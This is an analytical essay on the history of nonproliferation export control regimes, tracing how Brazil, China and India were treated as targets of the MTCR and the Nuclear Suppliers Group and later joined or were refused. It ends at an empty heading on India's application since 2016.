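Four months after Bonn, Brazil's foreign ministry was pleased with the improvement in relations with the United States, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Cable from Brazilian Foreign Ministry to Embassy in Washington* (1996). The ministry wrote that American firms increasingly saw Brazil as a partner in space applications and that fears about missile proliferation had largely gone. But Washington still seemed to it unwilling to encourage new competitors in the launch business, where Europe's Ariane rocket was outperforming American ones. This was only the ministry's reading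 of American motives, but it implies that security was no longer the main obstacle. Restrictions that also protect a commercial lead may well outlast the security concern, and American chip controls might do the same if they serve both purposes.

Cooperation with the United States grew in areas other than launchers. NASA and the Brazilian Space Agency's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1996) provided for a Brazilian humidity sensor to fly on a NASA satellite. In 2003, eight years after Brazil joined the regime, Zaborsky still described other members' help with the VLS, Brazil's satellite launcher, as a likely benefit, and named no launcher part that any of them had supplied.

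The United States also discouraged other countries from working at Alcântara. Monserrat Filho and Leister, in *Brazil-USA Agreement on Alcantara Launching Center*, recount a plan by the Italian firm Fiat Avio to launch Ukrainian rockets there. Fiat Avio invited the American company Motorola to take part, and Motorola consulted Washington, as American law required. The US government then sent Italy an unsigned note advising against the deal, and the Italian and Ukrainian firms lost interest. When Brazil proposed an agreement to protect American technology at the site, the Americans at first refused to negotiate unless Brazil gave up the VLS. Brazil refused, and after direct talks at the White House the two governments signed an agreement in April 2000 that let Brazil keep the VLS.

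The main terms were strict:

- Only people authorised by the US government would control access to American rockets, satellites and equipment, at all hours and in separate areas of the site.
- Brazilian customs officers could not open sealed American containers, and had to rely on a written statement of their contents.
- Brazil had to return any debris from a failed launch without studying or photographing it.
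- Brazil could not spend its income from American launches on developing or buying rockets or drones.
- Brazil could not accept significant equipment, technology, staff or money for the site from countries outside the MTCR, unless the United States agreed.

In return, the United States said it intended to approve export licences for launches from Alcântara, but kept the right to refuse them. Unlike the US launch agreements with China and Russia, the agreement set no limit on the number of launches. Monserrat Filho and Leister, who write from Brazil's perspective, think the ban on spending launch income was more political than legal, since nobody can trace money once it enters the national budget. During the talks, an American diplomat told the Brazilians that they had a right to build the VLS, but that "the US has the right to contribute nothing to it".

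The last term on the list required Brazil to help exclude countries still outside the regime, which made its membership useful to the United States in a new way. The term could have ruled out launches for China and India, although Brazil was already building satellites with China.

Supporters expected the agreement to bring in about $30 million a year. Opponents in Congress called it a surrender of national territory, and the government withdrew it in May 2003. The VLS had failed on its first two launches, in 1997 and 1999. In August 2003 an engine exploded on the launch pad, killing 21 people, many of them specialists. Better access to foreign technology might have prevented some of these failures, but there is no evidence in the accounts that missing foreign parts caused any of them.

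### Why Brazil joined

Lack of money best explains why Brazil's missile projects ended. Zaborsky reports that Brazilian arms exports peaked at just under $1 billion a year in the mid-1980s, during the Iran-Iraq War, and had fallen to $3 million by 1994. The three largest arms firms were effectively bankrupt. The missile makers had therefore lost their finances and their best customers before MTCR members made ending the projects a condition of entry. But lack of money does not explain why Brazil kept paying for a launcher or why it wanted to join the MTCR.

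Civilian rule explains more of Brazil's shift. The military left power in 1985, the 1988 constitution banned military uses of nuclear energy, and relations with Argentina improved until neither country needed missiles against the other. Brazil also accepted nuclear inspections, which were unrelated to rocket parts. Economic reform may help explain the timing. The export control bill stalled amid very high inflation and political instability, and passed after Cardoso had stabilised the currency and won the presidency.

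Brazil joined only two of the regimes, the MTCR in 1995 and the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1996, which controlled the space and nuclear technology it wanted. A general change of outlook should have led it into the others too. In 1993 its diplomats told Einhorn that the government was close to a decision on the Australia Group, but ten years later Brazil was still outside and its officials were dismissing the group as a selective club. Brazil seems to have become more willing to accept controls in general, and to have chosen which regimes to join by what they could offer. Bowen adds that it wanted to look responsible because it hoped for a permanent seat on the UN Security Council.

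This choice of regimes also supports the view that denial worked, since a country has a reason to join regimes whose members withhold technology from it. The 1990 message is good evidence because officials wrote it for their own embassy, not the public. Still, India was under the same embargo and on the same 1992 list, and it did not join until 2016. Denial may have made membership attractive to Brazil only because its civilian governments had already given up most of what membership would require them to give up.

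Fear of Brazil as an exporter explains the members' refusals better than their decision to admit it. They tightened their controls while Brazil was selling rockets to Iraq and admitted it when its arms exports had almost disappeared. On the cartel account, they should have courted Brazil during the years of rocket sales. That account fits Russia better. Russia was selling Brazil what the members withheld, and the United States dropped its objections to Russian membership within weeks of finding this out.

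The embargo, the return of civilian rule, the collapse of the arms market and the reconciliation with Argentina all happened within about ten years, so this one case cannot show how much each contributed. It does show that a target can be admitted without giving up its most sensitive dual-use programme, and that admission does not guarantee that members will sell it what they used to refuse. Brazil was also easy to admit, since it had little left to export and could not finish its launcher without foreign parts. A state that already makes its own chips, or soon will, would need less from the members and could ask for more.

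## Case history: China and the Nuclear Suppliers Group

China was a much stronger applicant than Brazil. By 2004 it had built a power reactor for a foreign customer, and it could build more whether or not the NSG's members approved.

### How far China was a target

Western governments refused China many goods during and after the Cold War. COCOM's embargo covered China as well as the Soviet bloc, and the US Congress banned arms sales to China after the army killed protesters in Beijing in 1989. The United States imposed sanctions on Chinese state companies in 1991 and 1993 for selling missile technology to Pakistan, and waived them about a year later each time. *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (Kan 2015), a study for the US Congress, reports that lawmakers approved a nuclear cooperation agreement with China in 1985 but allowed no nuclear exports until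 the president certified China's non-proliferation record, which no president did until January 1998.

None of these refusals came from the NSG, whose rule on full-scope safeguards never restricted sales to China. The rule mattered to China because of China's customers, above all Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons and does not open its military plants to inspectors. Kan describes China as the only major nuclear supplier that shunned the group for years. The NSG's members saw China mainly as a competitor with looser rules.

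The term "former target" therefore fits China's relations with COCOM and Washington, but hardly its relations with the NSG. It fits China's relations with the MTCR much better. Zaborsky wrote in SpaceNews in 2005 that the United States had viewed China as an "MTCR target" for two decades.

### Transfers and promises

China's most serious known nuclear transfer came before it joined the NPT. Abdul Qadeer Khan led Pakistan's uranium enrichment work and later sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. By his account, China gave Pakistan 50 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium in 1982, enough for two bombs, and the design of a weapon China had already tested. Khan had reason to spread the blame, but American intelligence reportedly concluded in 2004 that a bomb design he sold to Libya had come from China, which supports part of his account.

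China joined the NPT in March 1992 as a recognised nuclear power, which obliged it not to help other states acquire nuclear weapons. In 1995 it sold Pakistan 5,000 ring magnets, which are used in centrifuges that enrich uranium. The South China Morning Post's *The great wall against nuclear weapons* called this a clear violation of its commitments. In May 1996 China promised to help only nuclear facilities under international inspection. American intelligence still named China the "principal supplier" of Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme for the second half of that year.

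In 1995 the United States began to use the blocked reactor trade as a bargaining tool. It asked China to join either the NSG or the Zangger Committee, an informal group that interprets what the NPT requires of nuclear exporters. China was building a reactor at Chashma in Pakistan, and it chose the Zangger Committee because that group's rules let it keep supplying Pakistan. The NPT, unlike the NSG, requires inspection only of the plant and material that an exporter supplies.

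China took the other steps quickly. It issued nuclear export rules in September 1997 and joined the Zangger Committee on 16 October, shortly before a summit in Washington. It also promised not to start new nuclear projects with Iran. President Clinton signed the certification in January 1998, and China published controls on dual-use nuclear goods that June.

An American negotiator, Richard Stratford, had suggested that China simply adopt the NSG's dual-use list, since the IAEA had already translated it into Chinese. The Chinese officials said they could not copy it slavishly. When their list came out, it matched the NSG's down to the indentations.

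China gave up little by copying a control list and more by promising no new nuclear business with Iran, although that promise exempted two existing projects. In 2003 the director of the Central Intelligence Agency warned that Chinese firms might be backing away from the promise. A year later the State Department judged that the exempted projects were winding down and saw no clear sign of others.

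### The application

The NSG had courted China since 1997, when it began including the country in its annual outreach to non-members. In 2002 Chinese officials asked how the group treated existing contracts, and they asked again in Vienna in late 2003. By then the NSG's members had agreed at their plenary in Busan, South Korea, to pursue Chinese membership.

China applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group on 26 January 2004. Until then, its principles had required inspection only of the goods it exported. It said it would write full-scope safeguards into its law, or use an administrative order if the legislation took too long. This was the main new commitment it had to make to join.

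By mid-May nine governments had approved China's application. Another 21, all in the European Union, were holding back because of a dispute over other applicants. Russia was reluctant to admit Estonia and Lithuania, which had applied along with Malta, and the EU countries wanted to discuss all four candidates together.

Meanwhile, in the first week of May, China signed a contract to build a second reactor at Chashma, and Congress noticed the timing. (The Arms Control Association's *Congress Questions U.S. Support for China Joining Nuclear Group* gives the date as 4 May, and Kan gives 5 May.)

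### The House hearing of 18 May 2004

Ten days before the NSG decided on China's membership, the House Committee on International Relations questioned John Wolf, the assistant secretary of state for non-proliferation, at a hearing published as *Should China Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?* (2004). Wolf, who had chaired the NSG, was the only witness.

He argued mainly that China would have to follow the same rules as every other supplier, and would hear complaints from some 40 governments instead of only Washington. He pointed out that China had cooperated in the Zangger Committee for seven years. He conceded that Chinese firms were still selling missile and chemical technology to Iran, but thought that making NSG membership depend on ending those sales would halt cooperation on nuclear exports without stopping the sales.

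Most of the legislators who spoke were doubtful. Henry Hyde, the Republican chairman, called China one of the "principal sinners" in the spread of nuclear technology and asked whether it would hinder the NSG's work. Nick Smith, a Michigan Republican, saw some value in membership but pointed out that Russia was a member and had "a terrible proliferation record", which raised the question of why a seat would do more for China's conduct. Wolf answered that Russia was protecting its nuclear trade with India and Iran, and that China had no such trade to protect. But China had signed the Chashma-2 contract two weeks earlier, and later events also proved him wrong.

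Gary Ackerman, a New York Democrat, thought the administration was giving China something it wanted and getting too little in return, when it could, for example, have asked China to press Pakistan to tighten its export controls. Wolf replied that membership gave the United States less leverage than Ackerman supposed. Ackerman then asked whether Wolf had seen the Chashma-2 contract. Wolf had not, and did not know of any request to see it. American officials had asked for "full information" on the projects China wanted to exempt, but Wolf was not aware of an answer.

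Tom Lantos, the committee's senior Democrat, was less hostile to admission but had the most specific concern, that China would one day justify more reactors as "follow on contracts". Before China joined, he wanted a written and exclusive description of what the Pakistani deal covered.

Smith asked Wolf three times whether the rules would allow the same contract if China signed it after joining. Wolf said only that the NSG would exempt the existing contract. The rules would not have allowed a new one, because Pakistan did not have full-scope safeguards.

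Congress has no vote in the NSG, and Wolf believed the group would admit China even if the United States stayed neutral. But Washington told China that it expected support for two proposals by President Bush, which would have limited the spread of enrichment and reprocessing technology and required tougher inspections of buyers. At the plenary in Gothenburg, Sweden, that month, neither proposal won consensus, and Argentina, Brazil and Russia were among those that doubted the inspections proposal. On 28 May the NSG accepted China and the other three candidates. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Suppliers Pass on U.S. Proposals*, they became full members on 10 June, after an exchange of letters.

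### Chashma and the meaning of "grandfathered"

The NSG's exemption for deals that a new member made before joining was already unclear when China applied. Members tried to agree on clearer wording at a meeting in Vienna in March 2004, but one delegation blocked the compromise. The U.S. State Department's *Nuclear Suppliers Group Meet, Discuss Bush Proposals* (2004) does not name the delegation.

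China promised to follow the guidelines only "once admitted", which also left it free to sign the Chashma-2 contract in May. If it had adhered to them when it applied, the contract would have come after that commitment and been hard to exempt.

| Reactors | China's agreement to build | Status under NSG rules |
|---|---|---|
| Chashma-1 | Contract in 1991; running since 2001 | Built before China joined |
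| Chashma-2 | Contract in May 2004; opened in May 2011 | Members accepted it as exempt |
| Chashma-3 and Chashma-4 | Agreement in October 2008; financing arranged in 2010 | Disputed |
| Two reactors at Karachi | Reported in 2013, with a $6.5 billion loan | Disputed |

*Moving Forward on China, Pakistan, and the NSG*, by the nuclear analyst Mark Hibbs (2011), gives the fullest account of what members thought they had accepted. According to Hibbs, people present in 2004 recalled that China gave members a list of the goods it was committed to supply to Pakistan and said it did not intend to sell Pakistan any power reactors beyond Chashma-1 and Chashma-2. Hibbs does not name these people. If they remembered correctly, members had received something close to what Lantos asked for, although China evidently did not regard it as a limit on later sales.

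China and Pakistan agreed on two more reactors in October 2008, a month after the NSG lifted its safeguards condition for India. In March 2010 Hibbs found the two reactors listed on a display panel at a nuclear industry exhibition in Beijing. Until then there had been only rumours and unconfirmed Pakistani claims that the deal was settled.

The United States held that the sale needed a new exemption. In June 2010 a State Department spokesman said it appeared "to extend beyond cooperation that was grandfathered", according to The Express Tribune's *Pak-China civil nuclear deal to be okayed by NSG* (2010). The following month another official told Congress that the United States would vote against an exemption if the question arose.

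China first responded at the NSG's plenary that June, with a vague assurance that all its exports would follow the guidelines. In September its foreign ministry claimed that the third and fourth reactors were "based on" a 2003 agreement with Pakistan. China also stressed that the IAEA would inspect them. Inspection reduces the risk that Pakistan will use the reactors themselves for weapons, but it does not satisfy the full-scope rule.

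The Chinese reading has some support in how members described the exemption. Wolf had told the House that it covered "agreements and contracts" made before entry, which literally includes framework agreements. But if any general promise of cooperation could cover reactors not yet ordered, a state could sign one just before joining and keep selling indefinitely. China's reading would also make its 2004 list pointless. The American reading is therefore stronger, though it depends partly on a list that Hibbs described and that China did not treat as exhaustive.

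Members had no way to enforce the group's rules against China. Hibbs told the Washington Free Beacon in 2013 that members could raise suspected breaches in the group, but that it had "no enforcement mechanism". The United States had threatened to vote against an exemption, but China went ahead without requesting one. Members also could not easily issue a collective judgement against China, because the group decides by consensus and China was now a member.

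Hibbs reports that the other 45 members had no common position on how to respond in 2010, although several asked China to explain itself. The waiver for India, which the United States had sought and China had accepted while calling for "non-discrimination", had weakened their case, and Pakistan now asked for the same treatment. The United States also had other business with China and Pakistan. Official briefings on President Obama's meeting with Hu Jintao in April 2010 did not mention the reactors. An American official who objected to them in Beijing the next year also expressed support for meeting Pakistan's energy needs.

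In December 2010 a Shanghai paint company pleaded guilty in an American court to illegally exporting high-performance coatings from the United States to the Chashma-2 reactor, and a Chinese nuclear construction company did the same two years later. So the United States could punish firms for sending American goods to a reactor that the NSG had exempted, but it could not stop China from supplying its own goods.

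Hibbs and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, wanted the NSG to set conditions under which any state without full-scope safeguards could qualify for nuclear trade. Such conditions would have given China and Pakistan a legitimate route, but the NSG would have had to accept that its rule was no longer absolute. They feared that silence would damage the NSG's credibility more than this concession would. By 2014 China was discussing three further reactors with Pakistan.

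### The stalled missile application

China's dealings with the MTCR began before its talks on joining the NSG. China tentatively promised in 1991 to observe the MTCR's guidelines, and it reaffirmed the promise in 1994. The State Department later told Congress that the promise covered the guidelines but not the annex, which lists the controlled items. This left China to decide which items to restrict.

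In March 1998 the Clinton administration offered to support Chinese membership in the MTCR and give China more access to American commercial space technology. China was not interested. Its officials told the American envoy that they would welcome the technology but would not accept a link to membership, the Los Angeles Times (1998) reported, and they regarded the regime as a Western club.

By 2004 China had changed its mind. In August 2002 it had published missile export rules modelled on those of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). The regime's chair invited it to take part, and in September 2003 China wrote to the chair that it was ready to consider applying. It applied in July 2004, after two rounds of talks.

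The members discussed the application in Seoul in October but could not agree. "They're not there yet," an American official told the Arms Control Association, which reported the outcome in *Missile Regime Puts Off China* (2004). The United States had imposed sanctions on eight Chinese companies in the weeks before the meeting. Members did not consider China's admission at the next plenary, in Madrid in 2005, and the United States still opposed it a year later.

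The main objection to China's membership concerned its exports. The State Department had imposed sanctions on foreign companies 115 times between January 2001 and April 2005, and 80 of those sanctions were on Chinese companies. Zaborsky, who reported that count, also doubted that China could enforce its new rules. Only seven commerce ministry officials licensed all its dual-use exports related to weapons of mass destruction, and nobody checked what happened to goods after delivery. However, China had begun to act against violators. In May 2004, during the week of the Gothenburg plenary, it announced fines against two companies for missile-related exports. These were the first such punishments it had made public, and it did not name the companies.

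American officials also worried that if China joined, technology that members sold for its space launchers could end up in missiles able to reach the United States. Kan adds that membership would have exempted China from certain American sanctions, which were Washington's main tool against Chinese missile exporters. Critics also expected China to obstruct decisions.

In *Does China Belong in the Missile Technology Control Regime?*, written for the Arms Control Association, Zaborsky argued that membership would encourage China's recent improvements and help prevent backsliding. He thought it counterproductive to keep an active missile exporter outside. He also noted that China's first 16 months in the NSG had given the other members no cause for regret. That was true at the time, but he was writing three years before the agreement on Chashma-3 and Chashma-4.

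China's interest then faded. SIPRI attributes this to the long delay over its applications to the MTCR, the Australia Group and Wassenaar. In 2011 the foreign ministry wrote on its MTCR page only that China had "borrowed" the regime's guidelines and annex and kept up a dialogue with it. The MTCR application has never been formally closed, and NTI still described it as under review when it stopped updating its profile in April 2026.

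### Why the outcomes differed

China applied to both the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) and the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 2004, and the Bush administration could have blocked either application. The United States needed Chinese help with North Korea at the time, which may explain some of the goodwill over the NSG but not why that goodwill did not extend to the MTCR. China's importance as a supplier does not explain the difference either, because China was a major exporter of both nuclear and missile technology, and on the cartel account members of both regimes should have wanted it to join.

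American officials believed that China had largely ended nuclear cooperation with Iran, while Chinese missile parts were still going there. Reactor exports are also easier for a government to control than missile exports. A power reactor is a huge project, and a single state corporation was building the Chinese reactors in Pakistan. Missile exports were often components from many firms, some of which Beijing may not have been able to monitor.

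Admitting China to the MTCR would also have been riskier for existing members than admitting it to the NSG. China already had nuclear weapons and had been eligible to buy American reactors since 1998, so joining the NSG gave it access to few sensitive goods that it could not otherwise obtain. Admitting it to the MTCR would have risked helping a potential adversary improve its missiles. In the members' inequality, the gain from admission was large in both regimes, but the cost of access was far higher in the MTCR.

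The treatment of old contracts fits this explanation. In February 2002 Condoleezza Rice, the US national security adviser, told China to stop "grandfathering" missile contracts signed before its November 2000 promise not to help other states build nuclear-capable missiles. Two years later the same administration accepted an exemption for a reactor in Pakistan. A reactor under inspection did less harm than missile parts, so members could tolerate China finishing it.

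The terms on which China joined the NSG were nonetheless a weak test of whether it would refuse a sale it wanted to make. China had made most of its concessions by 1998, in return for access to American reactors rather than NSG membership. The new demand in 2004 was full-scope safeguards, which mattered most for Pakistan, the one customer whose reactor the members exempted. The members learned that China would not refuse such a sale when it agreed to build Chashma-3, another reactor in Pakistan.

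Strict terms at the MTCR did not secure better conduct either, since Chinese firms went on supplying missile programmes in Iran and Pakistan. But MTCR members conceded less, because China copied much of their control list into its own law without gaining a veto over changes to the list. In the NSG, China can block new rules and new members, including India. China's missile rules were weaker than the MTCR's, however, because they omitted the strong presumption against selling complete missiles and other Category I items.

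## Case history: India and the four regimes

India was a target for longer than Brazil or China, and it later joined more of the regimes than either. Its 1974 nuclear test led to the founding of the NSG, and its 1980 satellite launch helped prompt the MTCR. Yet India kept its nuclear weapons and missiles and still joined every regime except the NSG.

### India's quarrel with the regimes

India called its 1974 nuclear test a "peaceful nuclear explosion". The NSG's members still avoid naming India in their official history, which refers only to an explosion by "a non-nuclear-weapon State" (IAEA, *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic*, 2026).

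The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) counts a state as a nuclear power only if it tested a device before 1 January 1967. China qualified because it tested in 1964, two years after defeating India in a border war. India did not, so it can join the treaty only by giving up its weapons. In 1965 India co-sponsored a United Nations resolution that called for balanced obligations between nuclear and non-nuclear states. It rejected the 1968 treaty because five countries could keep their weapons without a firm duty to disarm.

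After the test, the United States stopped supplying fuel to India's Tarapur nuclear power station, and other foreign projects ended. Sood (2018) describes how this affected Indian policy in *India and Non-Proliferation Export Control Regimes*. He is a retired diplomat who set up the foreign ministry's disarmament division and led it for eight years. He recalls that some nuclear scientists came to treat self-reliance as an article of faith and any talk of needing foreign technology as heresy.

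India's space agency, ISRO, worked with American, Soviet and French engineers through the 1970s. In 1983 India began a missile programme and the G7 countries began to discuss missile controls. Once the MTCR existed, foreign cooperation with ISRO shrank, although a separate defence agency was building the missiles. Sood considers this unfair. But Speier objected to Brazil's launcher because its technology would also serve a missile. The same objection applies to India's launcher, so having two agencies offered limited reassurance.

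The best-known dispute concerned cryogenic engines, which burn gases cooled to liquid form. ISRO had arranged to obtain them from Glavkosmos, a Russian state company, for a satellite launcher. The United States imposed sanctions on both organisations. Nayan and Kolås (2016), in *India's Membership of the Missile Technology Control Regime*, date the sanctions to 1992, while Sood gives 1993. Neither Russia nor India belonged to the MTCR at the time, so the United States was applying its own law to a sale between two non-members. Because the engines were Category I items, ISRO's civilian aim did not help its case.

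India objected to the regimes partly on principle. Its diplomats called them a form of neo-colonialism and told the UN General Assembly that controls should come from open negotiations and apply to everyone. They also objected that the regimes restricted India's civilian programmes while China helped Pakistan build bombs and missiles, though Sood admits that the United States repeatedly sanctioned Chinese and Pakistani organisations from 1990. The NSG's members write in their history that almost all their refusals have concerned states with uninspected nuclear programmes. They offer this as proof of restraint, but it also means that a rule written for everyone mainly affected a few states, including India.

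### Export controls before any offer

India began to control exports while it was still outside every regime. Its chemical firms had been selling dual-use chemicals that reached Iran and Iraq during their war, in which chemical weapons were used. In 1993 the government published a list of controlled chemicals that matched the new treaty banning chemical weapons. In 1995 it added lists of nuclear goods and of special materials and equipment. In 2000 it replaced these with a single list of eight categories called SCOMET (special chemicals, organisms, materials, equipment and technologies).

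Sood gives two reasons for the change, neither of which depended on an invitation to join a regime. India was dismantling its general system of industrial licences and needed a narrower one for sensitive goods, and it feared that jihadist groups might obtain weapons of mass destruction.

India tested nuclear weapons again in May 1998 and declared itself a nuclear weapon state. That month Prime Minister Vajpayee's government promised parliament "stringent export controls" on the country's nuclear know-how. The United States imposed sanctions, and the NSG's members reaffirmed their guidelines at a meeting in Vienna in October. But Washington also began long talks with New Delhi about security and export controls, and had eased most of the sanctions by the time President Clinton left office.

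The two governments then exchanged a series of small concessions. Under a 2003 programme called Next Steps in Strategic Partnership, India tightened its controls and accepted American checks on how buyers used imported goods. The United States lifted sanctions on some Indian organisations working on nuclear safety and civilian space, and refused fewer export licences. In 2005 India passed a law against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. It covered technical knowledge as well as goods, unlisted items that might serve a weapons programme, brokers, and goods passing through Indian ports.

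### The 2005 agreement and the 2008 waiver

On 18 July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh issued a joint statement in Washington. Bush recognised India as "a responsible state with advanced nuclear technology" and promised to work for full civilian nuclear cooperation. Singh promised to separate India's civilian nuclear plants from its military ones and open the civilian ones to IAEA inspection. He also agreed to adopt the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, and to align India's export controls with NSG and MTCR guidelines.

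India decided which of its nuclear plants were civilian. According to Balachandran and colleagues, in 2008 it had 23 power reactors running or under construction. Six were already open to inspection under earlier agreements. India had built the other 17 itself and opened eight of them to inspection. The nine it kept closed had about 40 percent of the total capacity. Its military plants also stayed closed, though it shut down CIRUS, one of its two reactors for making weapons plutonium. India could therefore keep making bombs, and could use its own uranium for them if foreign fuel ran the inspected reactors.

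Congress had to change US law to allow nuclear sales to India, and did so in December 2006 with conditions that India disliked. The two governments then spent months negotiating what would happen if India tested another nuclear weapon. India would continue its voluntary pause in testing but refused to sign the treaty banning tests, while the United States insisted that a test would end cooperation. After its experience at Tarapur, India also wanted a guaranteed fuel supply for the life of its reactors. The two sides finished negotiating the agreement in July 2007, but it split India's governing coalition, and Singh narrowly survived a vote of confidence.

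The IAEA's board approved the inspection arrangements in August 2008, but India still needed the NSG's approval. NSG members could not agree when they first met late that month, because Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland wanted further conditions and India had told the United States that it would accept none. To reassure them, India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, restated the country's non-proliferation commitments in a speech on 5 September. India also promised not to supply enrichment or reprocessing technology, which can produce bomb material, to states that lacked it. The six governments withdrew their objections after telephone calls from American and Indian leaders.

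China had proposed no amendments of its own but had insisted that members satisfy the six. President Hu Jintao declined a call from Singh and then took one from Bush. The Chinese delegation stayed away when the decision came in the early hours of 6 September. According to Sood, this was because China did not want to be the only country blocking the waiver. Under a consensus rule, a government can let a decision it dislikes pass by leaving the room, without having to vote for it.

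The waiver gave India slightly more than the right to buy. *India NSG Exemption* (2008) shows that members asked their chair to consult India about changes to the guidelines, to help India apply them, but India had no vote. India signed nuclear cooperation agreements with about a dozen members, although ETV Bharat's *Strong Supply Chains, Talent Make India Perfect Partner For US* (2026) describes how a 2010 Indian liability law then kept private foreign suppliers away.

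### The Missile Technology Control Regime

In November 2010 President Barack Obama announced that the United States would support India's membership of all four regimes "in a phased manner". He also promised to encourage "the evolution of regime membership criteria", which was an admission that India did not meet all the existing ones. India was to adopt the regimes' export rules. It put the NSG and MTCR first because it believed both had targeted it.

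*India's Membership to the Missile Technology Control Regime* (Chaurasiya and Yadav, 2024) reports that India had voluntarily observed the MTCR's guidelines since 2008. India applied to join in June 2015, but Italy blocked the application at the Rotterdam plenary that October. Two Italian marines had shot dead two Indian fishermen off the coast of Kerala in 2012, and Italy resented the long legal proceedings against the marines. The two governments settled the matter between themselves, and Italy dropped its objection.

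On 2 June 2016 India announced that it had subscribed to the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary agreement among 138 countries to show restraint in developing ballistic missiles. Subscribers declare their missile policies every year and give notice of launches. India had helped draft the code years earlier but had not subscribed. Subscribing required little change from India, because the code bans no missiles and, according to Arms Control Today's *India Joins Ballistic Missile Initiatives* (2016), India already gave Pakistan at least 72 hours' notice of ballistic missile tests. India entered the MTCR on 27 June.

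India kept its missiles when it joined the MTCR, which restricts what members export but not what they build for themselves. Members had nevertheless made Brazil give up its Avibras missiles before it could join. They made no such demand of India, which had longer-range missiles and nuclear warheads to put on them. Brazil had already decided to scrap its missiles, whereas no Indian government would have agreed to do so. The MTCR's written membership factors are loose enough to allow both outcomes, so members could ask of each applicant roughly what they thought it would accept.

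India's new obligations concerned its sales, which now came under the Category I presumption and the no-undercut rule. Nayan and Kolås point out that state companies make India's missiles, but many private firms, some very small, make parts that could be used in them. Meeting the obligations therefore depends on how well officials can supervise a large and scattered industry.

### Wassenaar and the Australia Group

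India's entry into the two other regimes attracted far less attention. India wanted to build up its arms industry and perhaps export arms, so Wassenaar's lists of weapons and dual-use goods were relevant. Indian officials revised SCOMET to match them. The 22 weapons categories were fairly easy to copy because they cover familiar technology. The dual-use list changed more often, and India's software firms were watching new controls on encryption. India joined Wassenaar in December 2017.

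India told the Australia Group of its interest at the group's plenary in June 2017 and joined in January 2018. It fitted the group's criteria well because they require membership of the treaties against chemical and biological weapons, and India belonged to both. It had signed the chemical weapons treaty in 1993, ratified it in 1996 and declared its stockpile. India had therefore renounced both kinds of weapon long before it joined the group. Neither entry affected its nuclear weapons or missiles.

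Sood does not report any country opposing India at Wassenaar or the Australia Group. He notes that China belongs to neither, nor to the MTCR. China therefore could not block India, and India's government announced each entry with a short factual statement instead of a campaign.

### The refusal at Seoul

The NSG campaign was much more public. By Sood's account, India sent the IAEA its letter of adherence on 9 May 2016 and applied the next day. A spokesman for India's foreign ministry gave the application date as 12 May in The Hindu's *Early decision on India's entry remains in larger global interest* (2016). China had already tried in April to stop India from presenting its nuclear export controls to members in Vienna. On 23 June, the day the plenary opened in Seoul, Prime Minister Narendra Modi met President Xi Jinping in Tashkent and asked for China's support, which Xi refused.

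NDTV reported that members discussed India's application at a special meeting that night, and that China and several others opposed it because India had not signed the NPT. In its public statement, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2016) announced only that members had discussed the "Technical, Legal and Political Aspects of the Participation of non-NPT States" and would continue to do so. It did not mention an application.

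One factor in the 2001 rules is that a newcomer should be a party to the NPT, a regional nuclear-weapon-free-zone treaty or an equivalent agreement, and should "as appropriate" have full-scope safeguards. India met none of this. In an interview published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2016), Wang Qun, the ministry's head of arms control, argued that the NPT was a "mandatory standard" and that the whole non-proliferation system would collapse if governments kept making exceptions to the treaty. He also denied that China had opposed India's entry, saying that the admission of non-NPT countries had never been on the agenda. India's spokesman replied that the discussions in Seoul were "certainly not hypothetical".

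Wang overstated the rule, since the 2001 factors are not conditions, and France and Japan were founding members before they joined the NPT. But his argument is stronger than India's defenders allow. France had tested before the treaty's 1967 cut-off for nuclear powers, and Japan ratified the treaty soon after the group began. Argentina, the usual counterexample, already had full-scope safeguards when it joined the group. Since 1993 the group has admitted no newcomer without such safeguards unless the NPT recognised it as a nuclear power. India would have been the first to join with nuclear weapons that the treaty does not allow it to have.

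China's conduct makes it harder to believe that the principle was its only motive. It was building reactors in Pakistan, another non-signatory, without asking for the exemption that the United States thought necessary. In the same interview, Wang said that China was willing to work with India on nuclear energy. China could evidently accept India as a customer but did not want it to have a vote. Sood attributes this to status, because membership would have confirmed India as a legitimate nuclear power and ended the habit of pairing it with Pakistan. He says China felt the same way in 2008 but lacked the confidence to act alone.

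**Pakistan's application.** Pakistan applied about a week after India. Its foreign policy adviser, Sartaj Aziz, said openly that the strategy had been to have the papers ready and wait for India to go first. Balachandran and his colleagues set out the differences between the two applicants, from India's side of the argument:

| | India | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| Power reactors, running or under construction | 23 (in 2008) | 6 (in 2016) |
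| Open to inspection under earlier agreements | 6 | 6 |
| Opened voluntarily | 8 | None; it had no others |
| Reactors dedicated to weapons plutonium | 1, after closing CIRUS | 4 |
| Nuclear transfers to other states | None known | Khan's sales of enrichment technology |

Comparing plutonium reactors makes India look better than it should, because uninspected power reactors can also make plutonium. For an export-control group, Khan's sales are the more serious difference.

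Pakistan nonetheless had a reason to insist on equal treatment, because if India joined first, it could veto Pakistan's membership forever. John Kerry, the US secretary of state, tried to address this concern by promising members in a letter that India would judge other applicants on merit and leave regional disputes aside. The group's rules would not have bound India to that promise.

China was not the only member with reservations about admitting India. Sood lists Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Switzerland and Turkey as having them, and some members wanted India to sign the test-ban treaty or stop producing bomb material. *Balancing non-proliferation and commercial interest*, a Pakistani commentary in The News, credits Switzerland and Austria with standing by non-proliferation principles, and argues that the United States had less leverage than in 2008. Brazil's reservations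 are striking because it had once been a target too. It had opened its nuclear facilities to inspection, and India was asking for the same seat without doing so.

Brazil, Ireland and New Zealand also belonged to the MTCR, which works by consensus and admitted India that same month. Their agreement there makes it unlikely that they doubted India's reliability as an exporter. Their doubts at the NSG concerned the link between nuclear trade and the NPT, which has no equivalent in the MTCR. These governments might have yielded to pressure, as several did in 2008, but China's opposition meant that their position was never tested.

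### The application since 2016

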